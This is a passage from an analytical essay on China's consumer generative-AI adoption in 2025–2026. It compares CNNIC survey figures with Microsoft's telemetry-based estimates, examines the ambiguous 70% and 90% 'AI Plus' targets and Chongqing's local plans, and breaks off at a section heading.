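# China's consumer AI adoption and government targets at the time of the 2026 Spring Festival subsidies

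## The February 2026 argument and the terms needed to judge it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Most people in China who use it do so through phone apps, and the biggest apps belong to the internet companies that run the country's shopping, messaging and short-video services. Estimates of how many people use it differ. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share at 16.3% of working-age people in the second half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use, put it at 42.8% of the whole population over roughly the same months in its 57th report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The Chinese government wants AI in much wider use by 2030, and the internet companies spent heavily to get people to try their apps over the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026.

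That month, Savannah Billman argued in The Wire China (2026), a magazine about China's economy, that despite the excitement about Chinese models, people in China use AI at significantly lower rates than people in the United States and other major markets. Chinese AI, Billman concluded, is therefore far from meeting the government's aspirations. Billman attributed the low use more to demand than to supply, since Chinese companies already offer plenty of good tools, and described the holiday cash as the "push" that ordinary consumers need.

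Other observers saw the same season differently. The Star's *Tech giants in massive Spring Festival push* (2026) cited industry experts who thought the campaigns could give China an early lead in consumer AI that American rivals might struggle to copy. In May, a heading in Fortune (2026), which drew on CNNIC, described China as a "world leader" in adoption.

The dispute involves five companies and their AI apps. ByteDance, which owns the short-video app Douyin, launched Doubao, now China's most popular chatbot, in August 2023. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, relaunched its Qwen app in November 2025 and has been linking it to its shopping, travel and payment services. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, has Yuanbao. Baidu, the search company, has Ernie, an assistant inside its main app. DeepSeek, a specialist AI developer, has a free chatbot and publishes its models for anyone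 to download and adapt, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan (about $431 million) in incentives for the holiday, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). Much of this was given as red packets, gifts of money customary at the New Year and now often sent by phone. Alibaba also paid for food and drinks ordered through Qwen.

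### Four claims that can come apart

The article makes four claims that are easy to mistake for the single claim that China is behind. Evidence for one of them may not support another.

Testing the article's comparison between China and other countries requires a single measure applied the same way everywhere. The article uses Microsoft's adoption rate, which is 28.3% for the United States. It also reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but those counts don't measure national adoption, because a model's users may live in any country where it is offered, whereas an adoption rate covers the residents of one country. The result also depends on which countries are compared. The article refers to "other major markets" in one place and "other developed markets" in another. India is a major market but not a developed one, and Microsoft puts its rate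 at 15.7%, slightly below China's.

Billman acknowledges that all of this is hard to measure, for two reasons. People can download Qwen or DeepSeek and run their own adapted copies, whose users are hard to count. The big platforms have also been building AI into apps that people already open for other purposes, so a count of active users may include many who never went looking for AI. The first problem makes the counts too low and the second makes them too high, and there is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel.

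The claim that China is far from what its government wants can only be judged against a stated government goal. The article cites the Communist Party Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan, which call for more use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance, but it gives no numerical target. The well-known targets, over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, come from an August 2025 State Council document and concern devices with built-in AI functions and software agents that carry out tasks. Low chatbot use does not by itself show that China is far from these goals, because a hospital or a steel plant can adopt AI without its patients or steelworkers using Doubao.

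The article argues that because good Chinese tools exist and people do not use them much, the problem must be demand rather than supply. This works only if supply means the existence of good tools. The same article describes a shortage of computing hardware in China and notes that the United States holds three quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI. A company can have an excellent model and too few processors to serve everyone who might want it, which is also a supply problem. Low use also does not necessarily mean weak demand, since someone who has no internet connection or cannot type a question may want what a chatbot offers and still not use one.

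The remaining term, "push", could mean two very different things, getting people to try an app or getting them to keep using it. Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to reach older people and consumers in smaller cities, groups that have been slower to take up new technology. The Star observed that the key question is whether people will still order drinks or plan trips through AI once the discounts stop.

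Michigan Public (2026) carried an interview with Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver reached by the subsidies. Li is a loyal Doubao user but also tried Qwen over the holiday because Alibaba was giving away milk tea, which Li received. Whether Li counts as a Qwen user depends on how "user" is defined.

### What goes into an adoption rate

An adoption rate is the number of people who used generative AI during some period divided by the size of the group they belong to. Whoever calculates the rate chooses which users to count and which group to divide by, and headlines often leave out both choices.

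The period comes first. CNNIC counts everyone who used a generative AI product or service at least once in the past half-year. One question to a chatbot in August is enough to make somebody a user in December. App companies and the firms that track them prefer monthly active users, meaning the people or accounts that open an app at least once in a month, or daily active users, who must open it on the day in question. For any one app the count can only shrink as the period gets shorter. How much it shrinks says something about habit. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, gave Doubao 170 million monthly users and around 155 million weekly users in late 2025. If those two figures come from the same count, about nine in ten of the people who opened Doubao in a given month also opened it in a given week, which would be a loyal audience. (Monthly counts themselves vary a little: Asia Society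 gave Doubao about 163 million.)

Adding up the users of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao also doesn't give the number of AI users in China, because the same person may appear in all three counts. Li Hao, for example, was a monthly active user of two apps in February, but would count only once in a survey that asks whether people have used generative AI.

Adoption rates also differ in their denominators. CNNIC divides by the population of mainland China, counting people of all ages. Microsoft's figure, which the company calls its AI User Share or AI diffusion rate, covers people aged 15 to 64, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Other writers reasonably divide by internet users, since people who are not online can hardly use a chatbot.

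The effect is easy to see with CNNIC's own numbers. At the end of 2025 it counted 602 million users of generative AI and 1.125 billion internet users, in a population of about 1.404 billion:

602 million ÷ 1.404 billion people ≈ 42.8%

602 million ÷ 1.125 billion internet users ≈ 53.5%

The first and second lines describe the same behaviour, measured against different populations. Fewer than half of Chinese people use generative AI, but more than half of Chinese internet users do.

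The denominator must include everyone counted in the numerator. People aged 15 to 64, the range Microsoft uses, make up roughly 70% of China's population, or about 980 million. Dividing the 602 million by that group gives 61%, but the result is meaningless because CNNIC's users include schoolchildren and pensioners. A more cautious calculation counts only users between 20 and 59, who CNNIC reports are 68.5% of its generative AI users, or about 412 million people. All of them fall inside Microsoft's age range, and they alone make up about 42% of it.

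The gap between Microsoft's 16.3% and CNNIC's 42.8% must come from how the two organisations find out who is using AI. Both figures cover about half a year, so the length of the period does not explain the gap, and the calculation above rules out the choice of age group.

### Two official figures for internet use

The article's section on low adoption, "Online but AI-less", begins with the observation that "over 90 percent" of China's population uses the internet. The headline figure in CNNIC's report is 80.1%, which also appears in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), carried on the government's English-language website. The article's figure is not a mistake, because both figures are official and appear in the same CNNIC report.

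CNNIC's own figure, 80.1%, is the number of residents aged six or over who went online in the past half-year, divided by the whole population. The higher figure, 91.8%, is in a table near the back of the report. It measures "individuals using the Internet", an indicator that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency, uses to compare countries. ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) defines it as the share of "in-scope individuals" who used the internet from any location in the last three months, and the World Bank's *Individuals using the Internet (% of population)* repeats the three-month definition. Anyone who looks China up in an international database is therefore likely to find a figure above 90%.

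The ITU's definition should, if anything, produce the lower number, since fewer people go online in three months than in six. The phrase "in-scope" more likely explains the difference. Countries survey different age groups, so the ITU warns that their figures are not always strictly comparable. In its note on the 91.8%, CNNIC mentions how other countries commonly report the indicator but gives no age range or formula.

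Still, CNNIC's other figures suggest how much an age limit could raise the rate. CNNIC counts 279 million people who do not use the internet. About 63 million of them are under six, and the 80.1% rate includes them in the population even though CNNIC's definition does not allow them to be counted as users. Excluding them raises the rate to about 84%. More than half of the people offline are 60 or over. For people aged 6 to 59, CNNIC's figures imply a rate between 90% and 94%, depending on whether its share for older people refers to everyone offline or only to those aged six and over. CNNIC may not have arrived at 91.8% this way, but the calculation shows that one survey can produce both figures without contradiction.

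Over 2025, the ITU indicator fell slightly from 92.0%, the December 2024 figure in CNNIC's *The 55th Statistical Report on China’s Internet Development*, while CNNIC's own rate rose from 78.6% to 80.1%.

Secondary sources tend to omit this distinction. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), a widely used compilation, reports that 1.30 billion people in China, or 91.6%, were online in October 2025. TechRound attributes that percentage to CNNIC without mentioning that CNNIC's headline rate is much lower. DataReportal's figures imply that 119 million people are offline, compared with 279 million under CNNIC's.

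It also affects the AI figures. CNNIC's 602 million AI users are 53.5% of internet users by its own count, but about 46% of DataReportal's 1.30 billion. The Wire China's contrast is even starker because it pairs the higher internet figure with the lowest published AI figure. With CNNIC's headline figures for both, the contrast would be between 80.1% for internet use and 42.8% for AI use.

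## What the government documents ask for

Three government documents could contain the goal that Billman's claim depends on. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the directive with the 70% and 90% targets in August 2025. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the next Five-Year Plan in October, and the legislature approved the plan itself in March 2026, a month after the article appeared. It is hard to say what the two targets are percentages of.

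### The AI Plus Opinions of August 2025

The State Council (2025) released its "Opinions" on the AI Plus initiative on 26 August, in a document dated 21 August. Opinions of this kind are instructions to officials, in this case to every provincial government, ministry and commission. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

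The State Council wants AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields by 2027, and new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70%. By 2030, it wants that rate to exceed 90% and the "intelligent economy" to have become a major source of growth. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and a smart society. The two penetration rates are the only targets that could in principle be checked by counting.

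A smart terminal is a device with built-in AI functions. The State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. The list in the government's annual work report of March 2025, as summarised in gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), left out home devices and wearables. Neither list is presented as complete, but a household is more likely to own something on the longer one.

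The government documents require hardly anyone to do anything specific. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has to coordinate the work. Regions and departments must adapt it to local conditions and get "tangible results". The State Council did not divide either target among the provinces or set a penalty for missing it. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent get support and encouragement, and the public is encouraged to learn about AI.

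Some official and semi-official writers treated the 70% figure more as a forecast than as an order. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government carried on its English-language website, describes the rate as "expected to surpass" 70%. An article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (December 2025) went further, introducing the figure with 乐观估计 ("on an optimistic estimate"). The Opinions contain no such qualification.

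The government also cares whether ordinary people use AI. The section on consumption has one part on services and one on products. In the part on services, the State Council backs apps for efficiency and companionship, and "new service entry points such as intelligent assistants". Ordering milk tea through Qwen, as people did in February 2026, fits that description well. The part on products covers the devices listed above.

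The passages on daily life call for health assistants for everyone, AI learning partners and virtual teachers, and AI that helps with childcare, cares for older people and offers emotional comfort. Under governance, the State Council also asks officials to extend AI products into rural areas so that access does not depend on where people live. Billman is therefore right that the government has hopes for consumers, but it sets no separate numerical target for them. The 70% and 90% targets appear in the opening section, before the text divides into six fields, and no part of them is assigned to consumption.

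Three days after the Opinions were released, Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* that the planning agency had set out funding, reforms and other measures to carry them out, while warning against "disorderly competition" (a concern the market regulator later raised during the Spring Festival giveaways). Shortly before the National Day holiday in October, the agency held a press conference on how to get more people and businesses to use smart terminals and agents, according to MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents* (2025).

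### The Party's Recommendations and the Five-Year Plan

The Wire China relied on the Central Committee's Recommendations of October 2025, but took from them only a general call for wider use of AI. *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a report by the website of the state news agency Xinhua, quotes another passage, a call to "accelerate innovation in AI and other digital-intelligent technologies" and to strengthen the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Neither passage includes a number for adoption.

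That is a serious problem for the article's claim. If the goal is "more", any increase meets it and there is no final level to reach, so it makes little sense to ask how far away China is. The Party wants wider use than there is now, but that would also be true if 80% of people already used AI.

The passage that Cao and colleagues quote also fits poorly with the article's claim that weak demand is the problem. At least in this passage, the Central Committee was asking for more supply. It may have had industry and research in mind rather than chatbots, so the passage does not show that Billman is wrong about consumers. But it does make the Recommendations an odd standard for judging consumer demand.

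The Five-Year Plan, whose drafters worked from the Recommendations, has 20 main indicators, none of which measures AI adoption. They appear in a table at the end of the plan's first part in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The legislature passed the plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

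The closest target to one for consumer AI use is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This share measures what the industries produce, so a company that makes electronics for export can raise it even if no more people in China use chatbots.

Eight of the table's 20 indicators are binding, meaning that officials are held to them: years of schooling, carbon emissions, the share of non-fossil energy, air quality, water quality, forest cover, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. The other 12, including the digital one, are "anticipatory". According to the chapter on carrying out the plan, the government will divide up and assign responsibility for the binding indicators. For the anticipatory ones, which cover industrial development, it promises to create favourable conditions. Even if the table had included an AI adoption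 rate, it would probably have been anticipatory, and no province would have been responsible for meeting a share of it.

The plan discusses AI at length elsewhere. A box on the AI Plus initiative follows the same six headings as the Opinions, and its consumption section again promotes companionship apps, phones, computers and robots. It adds "AI experience centers", presumably places where people can try the products. The box also calls for widespread adoption of smart terminals and agents in service industries such as software, finance and transport, which is a goal for businesses. A later chapter on consumer spending promises common standards so that smart home devices can work together.

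Neither the State Council's 70% target nor its 90% target appears in the AI Plus box or the chapter around it. The drafters may have thought the targets needed no repeating, or they may have preferred to keep an undefined rate out of a plan whose results the government must evaluate. The plan requires a mid-term and a final evaluation, and the government must report both to the legislature or its standing committee. Those evaluations will measure progress on the 20 indicators. They could also discuss consumer use of AI, but the plan contains no figure to measure it against.

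The government's 2026 work report, its annual statement of priorities, calls for "faster promotion" of smart terminals and agents. The lines that China Electronics News quoted from it that May also contain no numerical targets. The 2025 report promised to "vigorously develop" the terminals and to support the wide use of large AI models. The emphasis on devices shifted from making them to getting people to adopt them, which gives some support to Billman's view that officials see a demand problem.

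Ministries have since filled in parts of the programme. One of the most detailed plans, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), is for factories rather than consumers. Its two appendices cover the use of large AI models in industries such as new materials, aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors, and the plan puts particular emphasis on agents.

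### Four readings of the 70%

The State Council's two percentages are therefore the best available test, but the State Council did not define the numerator or the denominator of either.

The Chinese wording of the target, in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率. The parts of the phrase are 新一代智能终端 ("new-generation smart terminals"), 智能体 ("agents"), 等 ("and others of the kind"), 应用 ("applications") and 普及率 (the rate at which something has spread). CSET's English translation omits "and other such applications". It also translates 普及率 as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so an English reader could easily think the government had set two different measures.

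Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, kept the missing words, giving the phrase as "intelligent terminals, agents and other applications". *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article for Science and Technology Daily, left out the devices and reported a target of more than 70% adoption for AI applications in the six priority areas. The difference matters because a plain chatbot is not a device and may not be an agent. Asking Doubao for a recipe may count towards the 70% if other applications are included, but may not if only terminals and agents are.

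Analysts at the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, found no guidance on how to measure the rate. They also noted that regions and institutions have leeway to carry out the policy according to their own conditions. They think the tight timetable is still useful because it gives institutions a reason to start using AI at once. If so, the target may have been meant more to prompt officials to act than to be checked three years later.

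**A share of people.** Geopolitechs took the 70% this way, predicting that AI assistants, agents and hardware would become daily necessities for over 70% of people in China. In a population of about 1.404 billion:

70% × 1.404 billion ≈ 983 million people

90% × 1.404 billion ≈ 1.264 billion people

The first figure is roughly equal to China's population aged 15 to 64. The second is about 139 million more than CNNIC's count of internet users in China. On this reading, the 2030 goal would require many people to come online, or to use AI through devices they don't associate with the internet, such as cars or televisions.

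The article's claim is strongest on this reading. CNNIC's 42.8% for the end of 2025 is well short of 70%, and Microsoft's 16.3% is much further away, although Microsoft's figure is a share of a narrower age group. But neither the target nor CNNIC's figure is a close match for the other, because CNNIC counts users of generative AI, whereas the target is for devices and agents. A pensioner who has an AI phone but never opens the assistant might count towards the target but not CNNIC's figure, while a student who uses DeepSeek on an old laptop might count only towards CNNIC's figure. The comparison also depends on whether having either a terminal or an agent is enough to count towards the target, or whether a person needs both.

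The government could instead measure the share of phones, computers and cars sold that have AI built in. Officials already produce similar figures. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, a draft plan for the large south-western city, puts the city's output of AI computers at 10.646 million, or 19.4% of the total. That implies a total of about 55 million computers, far more than the city's residents could need, so the figure measures factory output rather than use by residents. A national rate based on sales would at least describe buyers in China, but manufacturers could quickly push it past 70% by putting AI functions in every new model, whether or not anyone had asked for them. The holiday giveaways would barely affect it.

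A **share of devices in use** would rise more slowly than a share of sales, because people keep their old devices. Suppose that everyone replaces their phone every four years, that no phone counted as a smart terminal at the end of 2025, and that every phone sold from then on did. By the end of 2027, the share of sales would be 100%, but only half the phones in use would qualify. The market would have passed the 2027 target measured by sales, but missed it by 20 points measured by devices in use. If a software update can turn an old phone into a smart terminal, the share in use could also jump overnight without anybody buying anything or changing their habits.

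Both device readings need a rule for what qualifies. China Electronics News reported in May 2026 that the industry and commerce ministries, the market regulator and other agencies had begun to apply a new series of national standards, GB/Z 177-2026. These define intelligence in AI terminals, divide it into grades and explain how to test it. The grades are useful because the term is otherwise very broad. *For the first time, the industry consensus has reached*, from the state research academy CAICT, describes "terminal intelligence" as giving all sorts of equipment intelligent functions through advanced information technology, which could cover many gadgets.

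Even with the standards, someone would still have to choose the grade at which a device counts towards the 70%, and decide whether a car, a phone and a smart lamp each count as one device. If they do, lamps could affect the percentage more than cars, because people own more of them. Device grades also don't cover agents, which are software.

The rate could be read as the share of organisations (companies, hospitals, schools and government offices) that use smart terminals or agents. This reading fits most of the Opinions, which concern industry and public services more than shopping. The United States Studies Centre, too, describes the target as integrating terminals and agents across key sectors. Lin's version, 70% adoption in six priority areas, is similar, but it is unclear what 70% adoption would mean in the sixth area, global cooperation.

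Counting organisations would also make the target much easier to reach. A firm might qualify by using one agent in its accounts department, and a firm with five employees would count as much as one with fifty thousand. The country could pass 70% even if no Chinese consumers used Doubao or Qwen.

The wording gives some support to reading the rate as a share of people, because CNNIC uses the same term, 普及率, for the share of the population that is online. A share of devices is also hard to apply to agents. The number of AI phones in use can be divided by the number of all phones in use, but there is no obvious total to divide the number of agents by. A single rate for terminals and agents together needs a unit that can have both, such as a person, a household or a firm.

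This is only suggestive. The Chongqing draft calls its 5G rate 用户普及率, "user penetration rate", but the State Council did not include the word for "user". The government might also mean several separate rates, or an average of them. A share of people is a reasonable guess, and Billman could have strengthened the article's case by openly adopting it, but it should not be reported as the official meaning.

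### Chongqing's version of the target

Chongqing has now twice had to put a vague national target into its own plan, which offers one way to learn what the target means.

In December 2025, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) set a target of a rate over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80% by 2027. How ambitious these targets were depends on the city's starting rate.

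The next plan, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), dated 31 July, has a table of 13 indicators with columns for 2025 levels and 2030 goals. The 2030 goal for the adoption rate of AI terminals, agents and other such applications is 90%, but the table has a dash instead of a 2025 figure, as did the earlier draft.

At the end of the plan, the city says it will build a system for monitoring key AI indicators "in line with national arrangements". This suggests that Chongqing printed a dash because it did not yet have a settled way to measure the rate, rather than because officials chose to withhold a figure. It also suggests that the city was still waiting for guidance from Beijing, eleven months after the State Council set the target and seven months after the city promised to beat it.

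The city marks the rate as anticipatory rather than binding, and a note under the table describes all 13 indicators as a guide to direction and a reference for policy. The only two binding indicators concern content control. They require that no more than 5% of training data contain illegal information and that at least 90% of model output pass inspection.

The two versions of the plan also show how much a figure can depend on definitions, even for things that look easy to count. The draft puts the number of AI companies in Chongqing in 2025 at 89, and the final plan puts it at 392. The number of high-quality datasets is 340 in the draft and 85 in the final plan. Both versions describe the same past year, so officials must have changed what they included. They could do the same with smart terminals and agents, which are much more open to interpretation, and a city that can choose its own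 definition takes little risk in setting a target above the national one.

Chongqing's deadline for reaching 70% is the end of December 2026, a year before the national deadline. Unless the city states the numerator and denominator of any result it reports, that result will be as hard to compare with the 42.8% and the 16.3% as the target is now.

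## Microsoft's estimate from device data

Microsoft estimated the 16.3% in Billman's article from telemetry, the usage data that devices and software send back to their maker, not from a survey. Its researchers counted the Windows users who visited AI websites, then scaled the result up to each country's working-age population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Microsoft still cites the paper for the method behind its newer figures.

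### From Windows computers to a whole population

The method comes down to a multiplication:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The share of Microsoft users who use AI comes mainly from the logs of Windows computers and tablets. Misra and colleagues can identify visits to 19 named AI sites and apps in these logs, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's own Copilot. They do not mention a minimum number of visits, so a single visit may be enough to count someone as an AI user.

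The researchers count only people with at least 90 minutes of computer use in a month, or about three minutes a day. Our World in Data points out that this minimum applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, not to time spent on AI tools. A person who spends two hours in a month on other websites and one minute on DeepSeek therefore counts as an AI user, while someone who uses an old computer for ten minutes a week is excluded from the calculation. The researchers wanted to leave out people who do most of their browsing on another device, because including them would lower the AI rate. The minimum should therefore raise the estimate.

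Windows users can also refuse to send diagnostic data. Where the share who agree is above the world average, the researchers use the country's own figure. Where it is below, they mix in the global rate, and the fewer people agree, the more weight the global rate gets. Suppose 40% of Windows users worldwide share their data but only 10% do in a particular country. The country's own figure then gets a quarter of the weight. If 5% of its tracked users visit AI sites, against 15% globally, the blended rate is:

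(¼ × 5%) + (¾ × 15%) = 12.5%

This stops a tiny sample from producing a wild result, but it also drags unusual countries towards the middle.

To correct for device access, the researchers start with the number of Windows devices active in a country each month. They divide this by Windows' market share, taken from the web-traffic company StatCounter, to estimate the country's total number of computers and tablets, then divide that total by the number of people aged 15 to 64. Because some people own several devices, the result can be more than one per person, so they rescale it. The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.0, and the rest fall in between.

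This factor measures how a country compares with others, although it is labeled a share of the population in the formula. If the lowest country has practically no computers and the 90th-percentile country has one per person, a country with 0.4 computers per person gets a factor of 0.46. If the 90th-percentile figure rises to 1.25, the same country's factor falls to about 0.39, even though it still has 0.4 computers per person.

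To estimate the share of people who use AI on phones, the researchers multiply each country's desktop share by StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic there. They then add the two shares and subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both. They calculate this overlap by multiplying the two shares, which assumes that using AI on a computer makes someone no more or less likely to use it on a phone.

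Here is an example with invented numbers. If 25% of a country's tracked users visit AI sites and its device factor is 0.4, the desktop share is 10%. The result then depends on the phone ratio:

| Phone-to-desktop ratio | Desktop share | Phone share | Overlap | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3% | 37% |

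All four rows are based on the same people's site visits on Windows computers. The phone correction alone raises the estimate from 14.5% to 37%.

If a country's phone ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers replace it with that average, which makes the correction less predictable. With a regional average of 1.5, the cut-off is 2.7. In the example, a country with a ratio of 2.6 keeps it and gets an estimate of 33.4%. A country with a ratio of 2.8 is assigned 1.5 instead and gets 23.5%, so slightly heavier phone use lowers the estimate by about ten points. The paper's table of results does not include the phone ratios, so it does not show whether China kept its own.

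Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, which would make their estimate slightly too high. The error could be larger, since the true share would be 10% rather than 19% if everyone in the second row who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone.

The researchers divide by the number of people aged 15 to 64, but they describe no check on users' ages, so a twelve-year-old doing homework on a family laptop may be counted. They consider the age range reasonable because children and older people use computers less, and because a Pew survey found that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

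The researchers do not make separate estimates for countries with little traffic or fewer than two million people. Where they can, they pool these countries with their neighbours and give each group one rate. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda, share a rate.

The period the figures cover is less clear. Microsoft defines the rate as the share of people who used a generative AI product "during the reported period", which sounds like the past half-year that CNNIC asks about. But the technical paper screens users month by month and plots three-month averages. If Microsoft's half-year figure is an average of monthly ones, someone who used a chatbot only in August would count as a user in CNNIC's survey but in only one of the six months Microsoft averaged. That could explain some of the gap between Microsoft's 16.3% and CNNIC's 42.8%.

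### China's row in the table

The article's 16.3% is Microsoft's figure for China, not the world average, which happened to be the same in the second half of 2025. The table at the end of Microsoft's report lists the two separately. China's rate rose from 15.4% to 16.3%, and the world average rose from 15.1% to 16.3%.

The 16.3% figure for China is not a regional average. The technical paper uses a dagger to mark countries that share an estimate, such as Benin, Ghana, Mali and Nigeria (all 9.3%), and China has no dagger. The researchers may still have blended some of the global rate into China's figure if few Chinese users agreed to share their data, but they do not publish what share of users agreed.

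Microsoft now reports every quarter. The figures for early 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The next report came out on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which gives no rate for China.

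| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

On these figures, the American lead over China grew from 10.9 percentage points to 14.9 in less than a year. South Korea started 2025 slightly behind the United States and is now well ahead. India overtook China in the first quarter of 2026 with 17.6%. China slipped from 61st place to 67th, tied with Guatemala and Peru.

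China's rise of 0.1 points in the quarter of the holiday giveaways was the smallest of any economy in the table. If Microsoft's method could detect new users, the figure would suggest that the giveaways attracted few of them, a poor result for the companies that paid for the promotions. It would also fit Billman's view that demand is weak.

### Doubao is not on the list

The appendix to the technical paper names the 19 sites and apps. Ten are American: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok, Meta.ai, Perplexity, Character.ai, Midjourney and Khanmigo. The Chinese entries include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Alibaba's Qwen. The list omits the chatbots Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Microsoft may have extended the list since, but its reports on the second half of 2025 and early 2026 don't include a new one.

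This probably explains why Microsoft's report, which the article relied on, gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, although counts of app users put Doubao first. American services face restrictions in China, so if Microsoft looked only at the listed products, DeepSeek had few serious rivals there. The 89% would then be DeepSeek's share of a market without Doubao, as measured on Windows computers. This is an inference, because the report does not define "market share", but a count that included Doubao seems unlikely to leave only 11% for Doubao and everyone else.

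The omission matters for the 16.3% too. About 980 million people in China are between 15 and 64, so Microsoft's rate implies about 160 million users:

16.3% × 980 million ≈ 160 million people

Doubao, which does not appear on Microsoft's list, had roughly 170 million monthly users in late 2025, about as many as Microsoft's estimate implies for the whole country. Some of them were surely under 15 or over 64, and a few people may have had two accounts. Still, 16.3% is too low unless the app counts are badly inflated or almost every AI user in China also uses Doubao.

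The same list covers the American market much better, because it includes ChatGPT and most of its best-known competitors. The choice of sites therefore probably explains part of the 12-point gap between China and the United States in late 2025, but Microsoft's figures are not enough to work out how much.

### Phones and the flat first quarter

CNNIC finds that 99.6% of internet users in China go online by phone and about a third by desktop computer. CNNIC counts laptops separately, while Microsoft's "desktop" category includes them, so the share of people whom Windows data could cover is somewhat larger than a third. Most of the estimate for China therefore has to come from the phone correction, which contains no information about AI use on phones. Misra and colleagues assume that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the internet in general, and they say such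 assumptions are "difficult to validate".

There is a particular reason to doubt it in China. StatCounter measures visits to websites, so someone who uses Doubao's app or asks a question inside WeChat adds nothing to the ratio. The same goes for anyone who uses Ernie inside Baidu's main app, since the list includes only Ernie's separate website.

If someone with no computer installed Qwen in February 2026 to get a free milk tea, that would not change the number of Windows users visiting AI sites, the number of computers in China, or the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. Millions of people could have done this without moving Microsoft's estimate. The 0.1-point rise is therefore very weak evidence that the subsidies failed. It is better evidence that Chinese computer users did not visit the listed sites much more than before, but the subsidies did not reward those visits.

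Other features of the method push China's figure up. People who own a Windows computer are more likely to be students or office workers, and they probably use AI more than people who have only a phone. If so, the phone correction overestimates AI use among people who have only a phone. The way the method counts people who use AI on both devices also raises the estimate. These errors could be large, and without the comparison with Doubao's user numbers it would be hard to say whether 16.3% was too high or too low.

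### A fall that Microsoft did not report

The technical paper also gives a much higher figure for China than the 15.4% in its table. On a three-month rolling average, the Chinese rate rose from 8% before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 to 20% some months later, while the American rate stayed around 25%. Misra and colleagues described China as "rapidly closing the gap" and as the world's largest AI market, with more than 195 million users.

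The 15.4% and the 20% are consistent, because the researchers normally combine data going back to late 2024, and a figure that includes the months before DeepSeek took off will be lower than one for the latest three months. The 16.3% for the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. If China had reached 20% by the middle of the year and kept its users, as the researchers thought it had, the figure for the next half-year should have been around 20% or more.

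Microsoft may have kept the older, lower months in its later average. Or the rate may really have fallen from its peak, perhaps because people who had tried DeepSeek on a computer moved to Doubao on a phone. That move would lower Microsoft's estimate even if the number of people using AI stayed the same or grew. The report on the second half of 2025 shows a rise of 0.9 points for China and does not mention the 20%.

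The same research group's figures therefore put the gap between China and the United States at either 5 or 12 points, depending on which months are used. Billman reasonably used the newer and more widely quoted figure, but a reader of the technical paper three months earlier would have thought China was catching up fast.

### What Microsoft admits, and where the measure works

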